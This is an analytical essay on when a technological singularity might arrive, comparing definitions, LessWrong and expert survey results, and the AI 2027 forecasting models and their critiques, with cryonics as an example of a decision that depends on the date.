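# When the Technological Singularity Will Arrive: How Singularitarians' Dates Differ, and What They Mean for Choices Such as Cryonics

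## What is being dated, and by whom

A technological singularity is a period of change, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, that is too fast or too strange for people to foresee. Those who expect one disagree about its date by more than a century. Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity". The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted 2045 for two decades. The economist Robin Hanson once estimated from the past growth of savings rates that the economy might enter a runaway mode near 2150, according to *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg).

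Some of that gap is disagreement about the world. The rest arises because people use one name for different events, or quote different features of a forecast as if they were the same. The date matters to anyone planning decades ahead, and cryonics is the clearest example. Cryonics preserves a person at very low temperature after legal death, in the hope that later technology will revive them. Nobody has yet revived a person preserved this way, so its value to someone alive now depends on whether and when such technology arrives, and on whether they die before then.

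### The senses of "singularity"

Sandberg found nine meanings in use, with three main groupings: accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion.

Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of accelerating change. Each generation of technology supplies the tools for the next, so the pace keeps rising, and his singularity is the period when the pace becomes so great that it transforms human life for good. This sense is awkward for anyone who wants a date. If growth is exponential, every stretch of the curve looks like every other stretch, only bigger, and no year stands out. The forecaster has to pick a threshold and ask when the curve crosses it. Growth that outruns the exponential does single out a date. In the simplest model that Sandberg discusses, knowledge X grows as

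X′(t) = g · X(t)^φ

where g is a growth constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the discovery of more. At φ = 1 growth is exponential and X stays finite for ever. At any φ above 1, X reaches infinity in a definite year. Take X as 1 today and g as 2 per cent a year: with φ at 2 that year lies 50 years off, with φ at 1.5 it lies 100 years off, and with φ at 1.1 it lies 500 years off. A modest change in an exponent that nobody can measure well moves the date by centuries.

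Hardly anyone believes in infinite progress. Sandberg argues that a blow-up in the equation probably marks the point where the model stops applying, as singularities do in theories of gravity. Kurzweil found an exponent above 1 hard to justify, so his date of 2045 is best understood as a threshold on a very steep curve.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) described the singularity as a point beyond which foresight fails, where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The mathematician John von Neumann had already used the word "singularity" for the effect of ever faster progress, but Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence essential. Vinge allowed four routes to it: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that wakes up together with its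 users, an intimate link between computers and people, and a biological improvement of the human brain. His window of 2005 to 2030 is therefore a forecast of the first greater-than-human intelligence of any kind, so a good enough brain-computer interface would satisfy it even without a thinking machine.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became prominent for warning about the dangers of superintelligence, separated the same three schools in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He argued that the three ideas support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. The strong form of accelerating change holds that technology follows smooth curves, so one can predict fairly precisely when it will cross a threshold. Someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer hardware, to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts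 Vinge by predicting what minds beyond their own will do. They also contradict the intelligence explosion, because machines that think at the speed of transistors would outpace the old curve. Trend lines could therefore still help predict when the first such machine will appear, but they are a poor guide to anything after it.

The less common meanings of "singularity" can change the date greatly by definition alone. Some writers use the word for the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, where progress is at its fastest and begins to slow. D. J. LePoire fitted such a curve to the history of physics and got a midpoint of 1925, which would put the singularity of physics a century in the past. Hanson, in work separate from his savings model, fitted the growth of the world economy to three successive modes, hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. If a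 singularity is a change of regime, each switch between modes counts as one, and there have been several. If the number of doublings per mode stays roughly constant, the next switch falls in this century, well before Hanson's other figure of 2150.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Most of the people whose dates are in dispute rely on the idea of an intelligence explosion. The argument for it goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who set it out in 1965. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

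1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine would be better than any human at designing machines.
4. Humans designed the ultraintelligent machine. A better designer could therefore design something better than it.
5. The same holds for that successor, and for each one after it.

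Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need make. Many quotations omit the end of that sentence, which Vinge includes, where Good adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine before the end of the twentieth century, but the five steps don't support that date or any other.

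In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) made the argument more precise, so that opponents can see what they have to deny. He distinguished three levels: AI at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He claimed that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after, and AI++ soon after that. By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon after" he meant within decades; he was deliberately generous with both. He qualified each claim with "absent defeaters", by which he meant disasters, a lack of will to build the machines, or active prevention.

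The argument is weakest where it moves from one successor to a long series of them. A better designer can make some improvement, but that improvement could be small, and the next could take more effort. According to Yudkowsky, the strong version requires each improvement to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. At an average of 0.9, a first improvement leads to nine more in all before the process dies out, while at 1.1 the process can keep growing until it meets a physical limit. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that machine intelligence would keep the average above one for long, because good ideas tend to become harder to find as a field matures. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry kept adding labour and money as its research productivity fell eighteen-fold. Machine researchers might behave differently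 from the human ones behind that record, but it does show that step 5 is less certain than step 3 and needs its own evidence.

### Human-level AI, transformative AI and superintelligence

People often quote a forecaster's date for one milestone as a date for another. Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, can do the intellectual work that expert humans do. Chalmers used a lower standard, the level of an average human, which a system might reach years before it matched the experts. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether or not it resembles a human mind. In Hanson's account of growth modes, that shift from farming to industry cut the economy's doubling time by a factor of more than a hundred. Transformative AI could come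 before human-level AI, if narrower systems automated enough of the economy, or after it, if firms and governments were slow to adopt the technology.

A person can accept the earlier milestones and still reject the singularity, which is a further claim. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and argues only against the later growth in intelligence that a singularity would require. Someone who shares his doubts could expect human-level AI in 2030 and still think a singularity will never happen.

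Kurzweil's chronology shows how much the choice of milestone can matter. He expects human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. *The Singularity Principles*, from the futurist site Transpolitica, defines the Singularity as the emergence of AGI, together with the transformation of the human condition that goes with it. A reader who agreed with Kurzweil about when every event will happen, but used this definition and counted from the emergence of AGI, would date the singularity to 2029, sixteen years earlier than he does.

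### The singularitarians

Mark Plus coined the word "singularitarian" in 1991 for a person who believes in the concept of a singularity. Plus belonged to the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists who hoped to overcome ageing, death and most other human limits. The Observer (1995) reported that the group was enthusiastic about libertarian economics, nanotechnology and cryonics, and that it had a special handshake and a private vocabulary that included "cryocrastination", meaning putting off one's cryonics arrangements. Extropy Institute's *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* has one entry on cryonics and another on when the Singularity will occur. By 2001 "singularitarian" was familiar enough that More (2001) left it out of a glossary of Extropian coinages as too obvious.

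With Plus's permission, Yudkowsky gave the word a narrower meaning. *The Singularitarian Principles*, which he wrote in 2000, defines a singularitarian as a "friend of the Singularity", someone who works to bring it about and to make it go well. That year he also co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. At first he wanted to hasten the Singularity, but within eight months he had begun to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and the institute's work turned towards making such machines safe. The institute said it did not know exactly when the intelligence explosion would occur. It suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight and that better hardware alone would not solve.

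These ideas spread through LessWrong, the discussion forum Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and then into professional AI safety research. Thorstad traces the influence of the singularity hypothesis to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Alignment Research Center, Redwood Research, and Anthropic, a leading AI company.

Over time the label fell out of favour. The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its researchers Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) still offered "technological singularity", but only as an alternative name for "intelligence explosion". People in the same circles now mostly talk about AGI, superintelligence and "timelines", meaning a person's spread of probability over arrival dates. Ridicule probably played a part, since journalists had begun calling the singularity a religion for nerds. A few people still use the old word with pride.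 Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* mentions that its writer has it on his business card. Shared ideas and institutions therefore identify the group better than what its members call themselves.

Singularitarians' dates also come from a self-selected group. People who think a singularity is impossible have little reason to join a movement devoted to preparing for one, so the group's average date is weak evidence about whether a singularity will happen at all.

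### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast spreads probability over many years, and a single date summarizes it. The usual summary is the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the singularity has an even chance of having arrived. Suppose a forecaster considers ten dates equally likely: 2028, 2030, 2032, 2035, 2038, 2042, 2050, 2065, 2100 and 2200. Her median is 2040, halfway between the fifth and sixth dates. Her mean, or ordinary average, is 2062, because the two latest dates raise it. If she allowed any chance that the singularity never arrives, the mean would not be finite, which is a good reason to prefer the median.

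Quartiles show how sure she is. Her lower quartile is 2032, the year by which she gives about one chance in four, and her upper quartile is 2065, by which she gives about three in four. A second forecaster with the same median but quartiles of 2037 and 2043 would be claiming much more certainty. In a survey, the median is instead the middle answer when the answers are sorted by date, and it can fall in a gap between two camps, near a date that almost nobody chose.

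Older predictions seldom come in this form, but some can be converted to it. Good's "more probable than not" within the twentieth century puts his median before 2001. Vinge said he would be surprised by a date outside his window, which gives a range but no median or stated degree of confidence. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades but thought it more likely than not before 2100, so his median was between about 2040 and 2100.

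A date may also be conditional on arrival. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance that human-level AI comes before 2100 and says that, if it does, her median is 2045. Her probability for 2045 or earlier is then half of 70 per cent, or 35 per cent. Her unconditional median is the later year by which about 71 per cent of the conditional probability has built up. If she put the chance of arrival before 2100 at 45 per cent, her conditional median could still be 2045, but she would have no unconditional median this century. The proviso "absent defeaters" has a similar effect. A date that assumes no war, no ban and no loss of interest is earlier than the date a person should plan around, by an amount that depends on how likely those interruptions are.

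## How the dates are spread across the community

The longest record of what singularitarians expect comes from surveys of LessWrong readers, which volunteers have run in most years since 2009. The main rounds have included the question "By what year do you think the singularity will occur?" Respondents define the word themselves, so the answers mix several senses Sandberg catalogued. Even so, the answers show a clear shift, with the median moving almost half a century closer between 2013 and 2023.

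| Survey | Respondents | Dates counted | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | – | – | 2067 | – |
| 2011 | 1,090 | – | 2050 | 2080 | 2150 |
| 2013 | 1,636 | up to 1,195 | 2060 | 2089 | 2150 |
| 2022 | 186 | 132 | 2035 | 2043 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 558 | 391 | 2033 | 2040 | 2060 |
| 2024 | 279 | 193 | 2032 | 2040 | 2060 |

From 2013 on, the figures leave out dates in the past and, in most rounds, absurdly distant ones.

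Between 2011 and 2024, the upper quartile of the predicted dates came forward by 90 years and the lower quartile by only 18, which narrowed the range of the middle half from a century to 28 years. Some people in the early surveys already expected a singularity in the 2030s, but the large group that expected one in the twenty-second century has mostly disappeared.

The shift in the median date from 2080 to 2040 matters for personal plans because the date now falls within a typical respondent's expected lifetime. A respondent of the median age in 2011 was 25 and would be 94 in 2080, so they would probably die of ordinary ageing before then. A respondent of the median age in 2024 was 31 and would be 47 in 2040.

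### Did people change their minds, or did different people answer?

The big drop came between 2016 and 2022. The 2016 survey was the largest, with 3,083 respondents, and its lower quartile was later than the 2022 median. According to *2022 Survey Results*, the two rounds in between drew only about 300 people in 2017 and 61 in 2020, so it is hard to date the change more closely. The organiser of the 2023 round attributed the drop to advances in AI. He said the five years before 2016 had brought few striking public advances, whereas the five years before 2023 had been "a wild ride".

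The people answering had changed too. The share of respondents who worked in or studied AI rose from about 3 per cent in 2013 to 18 per cent in 2022. The share who had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, the series of essays by Yudkowsky on which the forum was founded, rose from 26 to 40 per cent. Both groups know the arguments for an early singularity better than a casual reader, and both may have been more inclined to accept them in the first place.

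This probably doesn't account for the whole drop. If nobody had changed their mind since 2016, the people with dates before 2043, who made up less than a quarter of the 2016 sample, would have had to supply half of the 2022 sample. They would have had to be at least three times as likely to take part as everyone else. With only 186 respondents this isn't impossible, but the 2023 round had three times as many and produced slightly earlier dates, so an unusual sample in 2022 is an unlikely explanation.

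The surveys still represent committed members much better than the forum's readership. In 2024, 27 per cent of respondents said they had written a post that reached the front page. The organiser did not believe this was true of LessWrong users in general and attributed the figure to selection bias. That survey also had half as many respondents as the previous one, which he thought was partly because he had publicised it less during a busy December.

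The series in the table ends before the AI advances of 2025 and 2026. The organiser kept most of the 2024 questions for the next census, as *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census Request for Comments* (2025) describes, and closed that census in January 2026.

### Problems with the question

A few extreme answers make the mean useless. In 2022 it was the year 9476, but removing three of the 135 answers brought it down to 2059, while the median moved by half a year. In 2013 some people filled the answer box with nines, and the raw mean was about 167 billion. Excluding extreme answers more carefully doesn't solve the problem, because the mean then depends on the cutoff the organiser chooses. The 2023 mean is 2071 with all future dates included and 2059 without those from 2500 onwards, while the quartiles are the same in both cases.

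Some of the far-future answers may be serious, because the early question didn't say whether respondents should assume that a singularity would happen. One respondent in 2011 didn't assume it and gave the year by which his total probability reached 50 per cent, which was much later than the year he would have given otherwise. Another pointed out that someone who thought a singularity only 50.01 per cent likely ever to occur would then have to name a year near the end of the period in which they thought it could happen. A moderate sceptic could therefore honestly give a date thousands of years away.

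The 2012 survey removed the ambiguity by asking for the conditional date. The medians for 2009 and 2011 may mix two different quantities, so the apparent delay from 2067 to 2080 between those surveys deserves little weight. The fall after 2013 is more reliable because later surveys kept almost the same wording as the 2012 survey.

Conditional wording has its own drawback, because outright sceptics can leave the box blank and disappear from the result. In the 2023 survey, 526 people answered a neighbouring question in the same part, but only 397 gave a date for the singularity. Some of the other 129 will have found the question too vague or simply skipped it. For a rough upper estimate, suppose they all meant "never" and were counted as later than every dated answer. The median would then fall about two-thirds of the way through the dated answers instead of halfway, somewhere between 2040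 and 2060. Abstention could therefore make the community's median date look up to two decades too early, though the true effect is probably smaller.

Anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number already seen, may also have affected the 2011 answers. An earlier question in that survey, about catastrophes, mentioned the year 2100. After 104 responses the organiser changed the order of the questions and compared the dates given before and after. He found no significant difference, and the trend was the opposite of what anchoring would predict. This is only mildly reassuring, because he used a t-test, which compares means. Unless he first removed the extreme answers, their scatter would have hidden all but a very large effect.

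Respondents also tend to choose round years. The upper quartile was 2150 in five consecutive surveys ending in 2016, and 2060 in the three from 2022 to 2024. When many respondents choose the same year, a quartile can stay at that year while opinions shift, then jump. The unchanged median of 2040 in 2023 and 2024 is therefore weak evidence that opinions stayed the same. The lower quartile, where people are more likely to name a specific year, moved earlier, from 2035 to 2033 to 2032.

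### Human-level AI and the singularity in the same polls

In 2023 the organiser also asked when AI would be able to do the "intellectual tasks that expert humans currently do". The median answer was 2030, ten years before the median for the singularity. The quartiles were 2026 and 2035, or 2027 and 2035 without the 31 people who gave 2023 or earlier. The organiser conceded that the wording allowed those 31 to think it had already happened. GPT-4 could already do some tasks that experts do, and the question did not specify all of them. The median of 2030 is therefore partly a date for a weaker milestone than human-level AI.

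The gap between the two milestones widens from six years at the lower quartile to ten at the median and 25 at the upper quartile. These are differences between two sets of sorted answers, so they don't show how long any one person expects the gap to be.

A poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, used the same two questions. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* reports medians of 2035 for expert-level AI and 2038.5 for the singularity. These voters expected expert-level AI five years later than the LessWrong respondents did and the singularity slightly earlier, so their two medians were only three and a half years apart. Voters also estimated when the world would "get crazy", and their median was 2035, the same as for expert-level AI.

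The half-year in 2038.5 is an artefact of the poll's slider. Voters chose among 21 positions, which ran year by year from 2026 to 2030, then in growing steps to 2300, followed by "later" and "never". There was no position between 2037 and 2040, so an even split between those two years produced the midpoint. On a continuous scale, the median for expert-level AI would have been about 2034. Unlike the LessWrong question, the slider let people who expected no singularity vote "never" and push the median later, so missing sceptics explain less of the poll's early result.

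Some sceptics objected to the exercise altogether. One commenter on *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* put the chance of AGI by 2035, on a stricter definition than the poll's, at much less than one in 10,000, yet said he had no idea how to name a median year. He could judge the next 20 years, with difficulty, but not the next 275. A question that asks for a single year gives people like him no good way to answer.

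The forum poll is also less independent of the LessWrong surveys than it looks. In the 2024 census, 57 per cent of those who answered considered themselves effective altruists, at least in part. The two results are best treated as overlapping samples of one community, whose forecasts put expert-level AI in the first half of the 2030s and the singularity around 2040.

### How unsure each person is

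The LessWrong quartiles show how much people disagree but not how sure each person is, which someone deciding how much to save or insure also needs to know. An older survey of a related group gives some idea of that. In 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute questioned 35 people at its Winter Intelligence conference on the impacts of AGI. According to AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey*, the institute asked them to assume that "no global catastrophe halts progress" and name the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence. They could also answer "never".

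The median dates were 2028 for an outside chance, 2050 for a 50 per cent chance and 2150 for near-certainty, so the typical participant's own range covered more than a century. The middle half of participants' 50 per cent dates ran only from 2040 to 2080. That narrower range measures disagreement between participants, and a reader who saw only this range would think them far more confident than they were. If LessWrong respondents are similar, the 2024 quartiles of 2032 and 2060 understate a typical respondent's own uncertainty.

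Other groups interested in AGI gave similar or earlier dates for human-level AI in those years. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* lists medians of 2040 for 21 people at the AGI-09 conference, 2035 for 37 people whom Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012, and 2040 for 72 people at AGI-12. These dates are 40 to 45 years earlier than the 2011 LessWrong median of 2080 for the singularity. Part of the difference must come from the milestone, since a singularity normally follows human-level AI. Part probably comes from self-selection, which is likely to be even stronger at a conference on building AGI than on LessWrong.

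### What people outside the community expect

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, has carried out the best-known surveys of machine-learning researchers. Its main milestone is "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2016 survey, the researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance of reaching this point by 2061. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) reports 2059 for the later survey. Both dates assume that scientific work continues without major disruption. The combined date therefore moved two years earlier between the surveys, while the LessWrong median for the singularity moved at least 17 years earlier over the same period.

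This definition is much more demanding than the one on LessWrong, and the group chose it for that reason. AI Impacts' *Some survey results* explains that earlier surveys had put human-level AI between 2035 and 2050, and that the group feared respondents had been imagining a fairly low standard of performance. With the new definition, the median answer to the most similar question in 2016 was 2057, despite several years of rapid progress in machine learning. The new wording can't explain the whole difference, because the earlier surveys had drawn on different people. The 2016 survey allows a cleaner comparison, because it also asked about the same milestone in terms of occupations and the full automation of labour. Researchers gave far later dates for that than for machines doing every task. The two ideas are nearly the same, so the researchers can't have had settled views about either.

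The most useful recent comparison is *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026). The median date for AGI was 2050 among its experts and 2047 among its superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. AGI here means AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both medians assume that AGI comes before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely. Treated as one person's beliefs, the expert figures imply a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 and an unconditional median some years later.

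The median LessWrong respondent in 2023 expected AI to do expert intellectual work twenty years before the experts' date for AGI. Differing definitions explain much of this gap. A system that matched most experts at most tasks would satisfy many LessWrong respondents, whereas a single profession that AI could not yet master would delay the institute's date. But the definitions are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the experts answered in spring 2026, with more than two further years of AI progress to go on, and still put AGI later than the LessWrong median for the singularity itself.

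The institute's questions have also had problems. In a round published in late 2025, it described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would pick each one as the best match at the end of 2030. It then reported these shares as probabilities, which drew criticism. A panellist certain that 60 per cent of the panel would choose the moderate scenario would appear to give it a 60 per cent chance, despite being sure it would win the vote.

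The dates are much earlier on Metaculus, a public forecasting site where anyone can enter a prediction. In July 2026, the median forecast for "weakly general AI" was August 2028, based on about 1,800 forecasters. That milestone requires a single system to pass a short set of tests, including a conversation test, school-level exam questions and an old video game. The median for the "first general AI system", which must also show physical skill by assembling a model car, was October 2032, about four years later.

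The Metaculus date for weakly general AI moved later between 2025 and 2026, so expectations haven't moved in only one direction. But Metaculus only partly reflects views from outside the community. In the 2024 LessWrong census, 38 per cent of those who answered considered themselves, at least in part, members of the forecasting community.

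## The case for a date before the mid-2030s

A quarter of the LessWrong respondents in 2024 expected the singularity by 2032. The usual argument for such an early date is that AI might do AI research itself. AI systems would take over the coding, then the rest of the research, and the faster research would soon produce superintelligence. This is Good's argument with a starting point that forecasters can try to measure.

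The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group founded by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has turned the argument into a numerical model. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent before the end of 2027, along with supporting forecasts. His main co-author, Eli Lifland, ranks first in RAND's forecasting initiative, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

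### From automated coding to superintelligence

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI Futures Model*, replaced the original forecasts with a new model built around five milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Code so well that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Match the judgement of the best human researcher, and so do all AI research without people |
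| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the company's best researcher by twice the margin by which that person exceeds its median researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match or beat the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task |
| Superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional, at virtually every cognitive task |

Top-expert-dominating AI is the closest of these to human-level AI, and it normally arrives after AI has automated AI research. The argument therefore depends only on a machine that is very good at that one kind of work, rather than one that can do everything an expert can.

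An automated coder speeds up research, but only to a point, because experiments need computing power and faster coding doesn't supply any more of it. Progress then depends on research taste, the skill of choosing the right experiments and learning as much as possible from each. Once AI systems are better at this than any person, each gain in research taste helps them find the next.

Whether that loop accelerates depends on a ratio, b, which is the time one doubling of research speed takes divided by the time the previous doubling took, assuming AI has fully automated research and only its research taste improves from then on. In the AI 2027 model b was about 0.7, and in the newer model its median is 1.2. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take about 19 months at 0.7 and 13 years at 1.2. Good ideas become harder to find, which was Thorstad's objection to the intelligence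 explosion, and in the newer model's central estimate this outweighs the improvement in taste. Successive doublings get faster in only 38 per cent of its simulations.

The actual transition from an automated coder to superintelligence could still be quick, because companies would keep adding computing power and automating other work. At the end of 2025 Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance that it would take no more than a year, and a 60 per cent chance that it would take no more than three. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on the length of this transition than on the date of the automated coder, because so few people have studied the transition.

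Sceptics reply that today's systems lack abilities that a researcher needs. Kokotajlo is unpersuaded by the general objection, because he sees the last ten years of AI as "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome", but he takes two gaps seriously: learning continually on the job and learning from few examples. He doubts that AI must close either gap before it can speed up research dramatically. A company could keep retraining its models on what all its working agents had learned, and could give each agent a huge store of files as memory. If that were enough to automate most of the research, the automated researchers could work on whatever abilities were still missing.

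### The task horizon and the curve that reaches infinity

The project first used the task horizon to estimate when the automated coder would arrive. The task horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has found that the horizon doubles every few months. The forecaster decides what horizon an automated coder would need and extends the trend to find when AI systems would reach it.

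The AI 2027 version used a slightly more demanding milestone, the superhuman coder. It started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 per cent success, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, which is about 16 doublings away, or six years at a constant rate. AI 2027 also gave roughly 40 per cent probability to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

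In June 2025 a computational physicist attacked that curve in detail: titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, wrote out the equation that the project had left implicit in its code. In its general form it is

H(t) = H₀ · (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

where H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ the first doubling time and α the fraction by which each doubling shortens. With α at 0.1 the exponent is about −6.6. As t approaches T₀/α the bracket approaches zero, and the negative exponent sends the horizon to infinity. With the authors' numbers this happens after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon.

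On this curve, a ten-year horizon is about 37 months away. If the best AI could manage only tasks of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the wait would grow by eight months, compared with more than 13 years if the doubling time were constant. titotal reports that a Reddit user put the 15-nanosecond figure into the project's own code and found that the most common date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The forecast barely depends on how capable AI is today, so its early date comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve.

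The shape of the curve was also unclear from the data. METR had only eleven measurements when titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three parameters. Both fitted closely, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months by then.

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 bounty for the mistakes found and agreed that a graph they had shared widely did not represent the model's typical output. In a fuller reply, AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, they rejected most of the criticisms and denied that the mistakes made the model bad. On the curve, Lifland argued that extending the length of tasks an AI can do should eventually get easier, because an AI that can do a hundred-year project probably needs few new skills for a thousand-year one, whereas going from one-day tasks to ten-day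 tasks may require many. He also thought the nanosecond test unfair, because he had chosen the rate of acceleration with the present horizon in mind and would have expected much less acceleration if the horizon had started far lower.

That is a fair answer to the nanosecond test, but it makes α a matter of judgement, and that judgement changes the forecast by years. In December 2025 Kokotajlo reran the new model with a plain exponential and his other settings unchanged. The forecast for the automated coder moved back five years, to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of about four months suggested by METR's recent data, the forecast was 2030. Someone who rejects the superexponential curve can therefore still expect automated coding before the mid-2030s, though superintelligence by then becomes much less likely.

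Another of titotal's criticisms has held up better than the forecasters first allowed. The AI 2027 model assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research on the way to a superhuman coder. When titotal ran this part of the model backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated the speed-up from AI tools at between 3 and 30 per cent. The forecasters said at the time that they hadn't looked closely at this issue. When they rebuilt the model, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031 on central settings, and smaller early speed-ups accounted for about two of those five years. The old code had contained a bug and ignored diminishing returns to software research. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, the need for computing power to run experiments added about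 another, and revised settings added roughly one more.

### Coding uplift and revenue

In August 2026 the project added two more ways to date the automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that nobody knows what task horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to rely on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they follow the quantity "uplift minus 1" and, in the simple version of the method, assume that it doubles at regular intervals. The wait for an automated coder is then

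D · log₂[(U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1)]

where D is the doubling time, U₀ the uplift today and U₁ the uplift at which an automated coder exists. Kokotajlo's median estimates were 5 months, 2 and 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the formula gives these dates when one input changes and the others stay at his values:

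| Input changed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today 1.04 instead of 2 | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift today 4 instead of 2 | Autumn 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months instead of 5 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time 10 months instead of 5 | Early 2030 |
| Uplift needed 32 instead of 20 | September 2028 |

The main advantage of using uplift instead of the task horizon is that a large error in the required uplift moves the date by only a few months (last row). Estimates of the task horizon an automated coder needs ranged from six weeks to ten years in the AI 2027 forecasts alone.

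The uncertainty moves to the other inputs. Kokotajlo took 1.04 as a rough lower bound for uplift today because METR had measured speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its own figures were too low, since people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. The uplift reported in the company's surveys had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean a doubling time of only two months. But the earlier figure was a median for thirty heavy users of its coding tool, and the later one was a geometric mean. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the later survey concerned an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo raised it to 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who sensed slower growth.

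A reader of the AI Futures Project blog raised a more basic objection to uplift: speeding up human coders isn't the same as replacing them. A tool that made every engineer thirty times faster could still be useless without an engineer. A reply on the blog defended the measure, arguing that AI is taking over coding gradually, so uplift shows how near it is to doing the whole job. That is plausible unless some part of the work stays with humans, in which case uplift might pass 20 while an automated coder is still a long way off.

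The revenue method links a company's revenue to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. So far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point gain, and the leading models have recently gained about 15 points a year. The forecaster guesses how much revenue the leading AI company would earn when it has an automated coder, finds the matching score and estimates when models will reach it. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift but less directly related to automated coding. Competition could hold prices down while models improve, or revenue could grow because more people use models that are no better.

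A cruder forecast extrapolates revenue instead of the index. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. They called this method somewhat silly, since every earlier technology boom levelled off, but gave it a little weight because AI could in principle do every kind of work.

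The horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates in August, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. All three feed into one model, so an error in its forecast of computing power would shift them together. The same few people also chose the settings for each method. They said they had tried not to look at the results before choosing, but admitted that they might have favoured their existing views. Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he chose his own uplift settings.

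### How the authors' dates have moved

In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the timeline in *AI 2027* was close to Kokotajlo's median when its authors began writing. The story was never a straightforward statement of when they expected superintelligence. By mid-2025 Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

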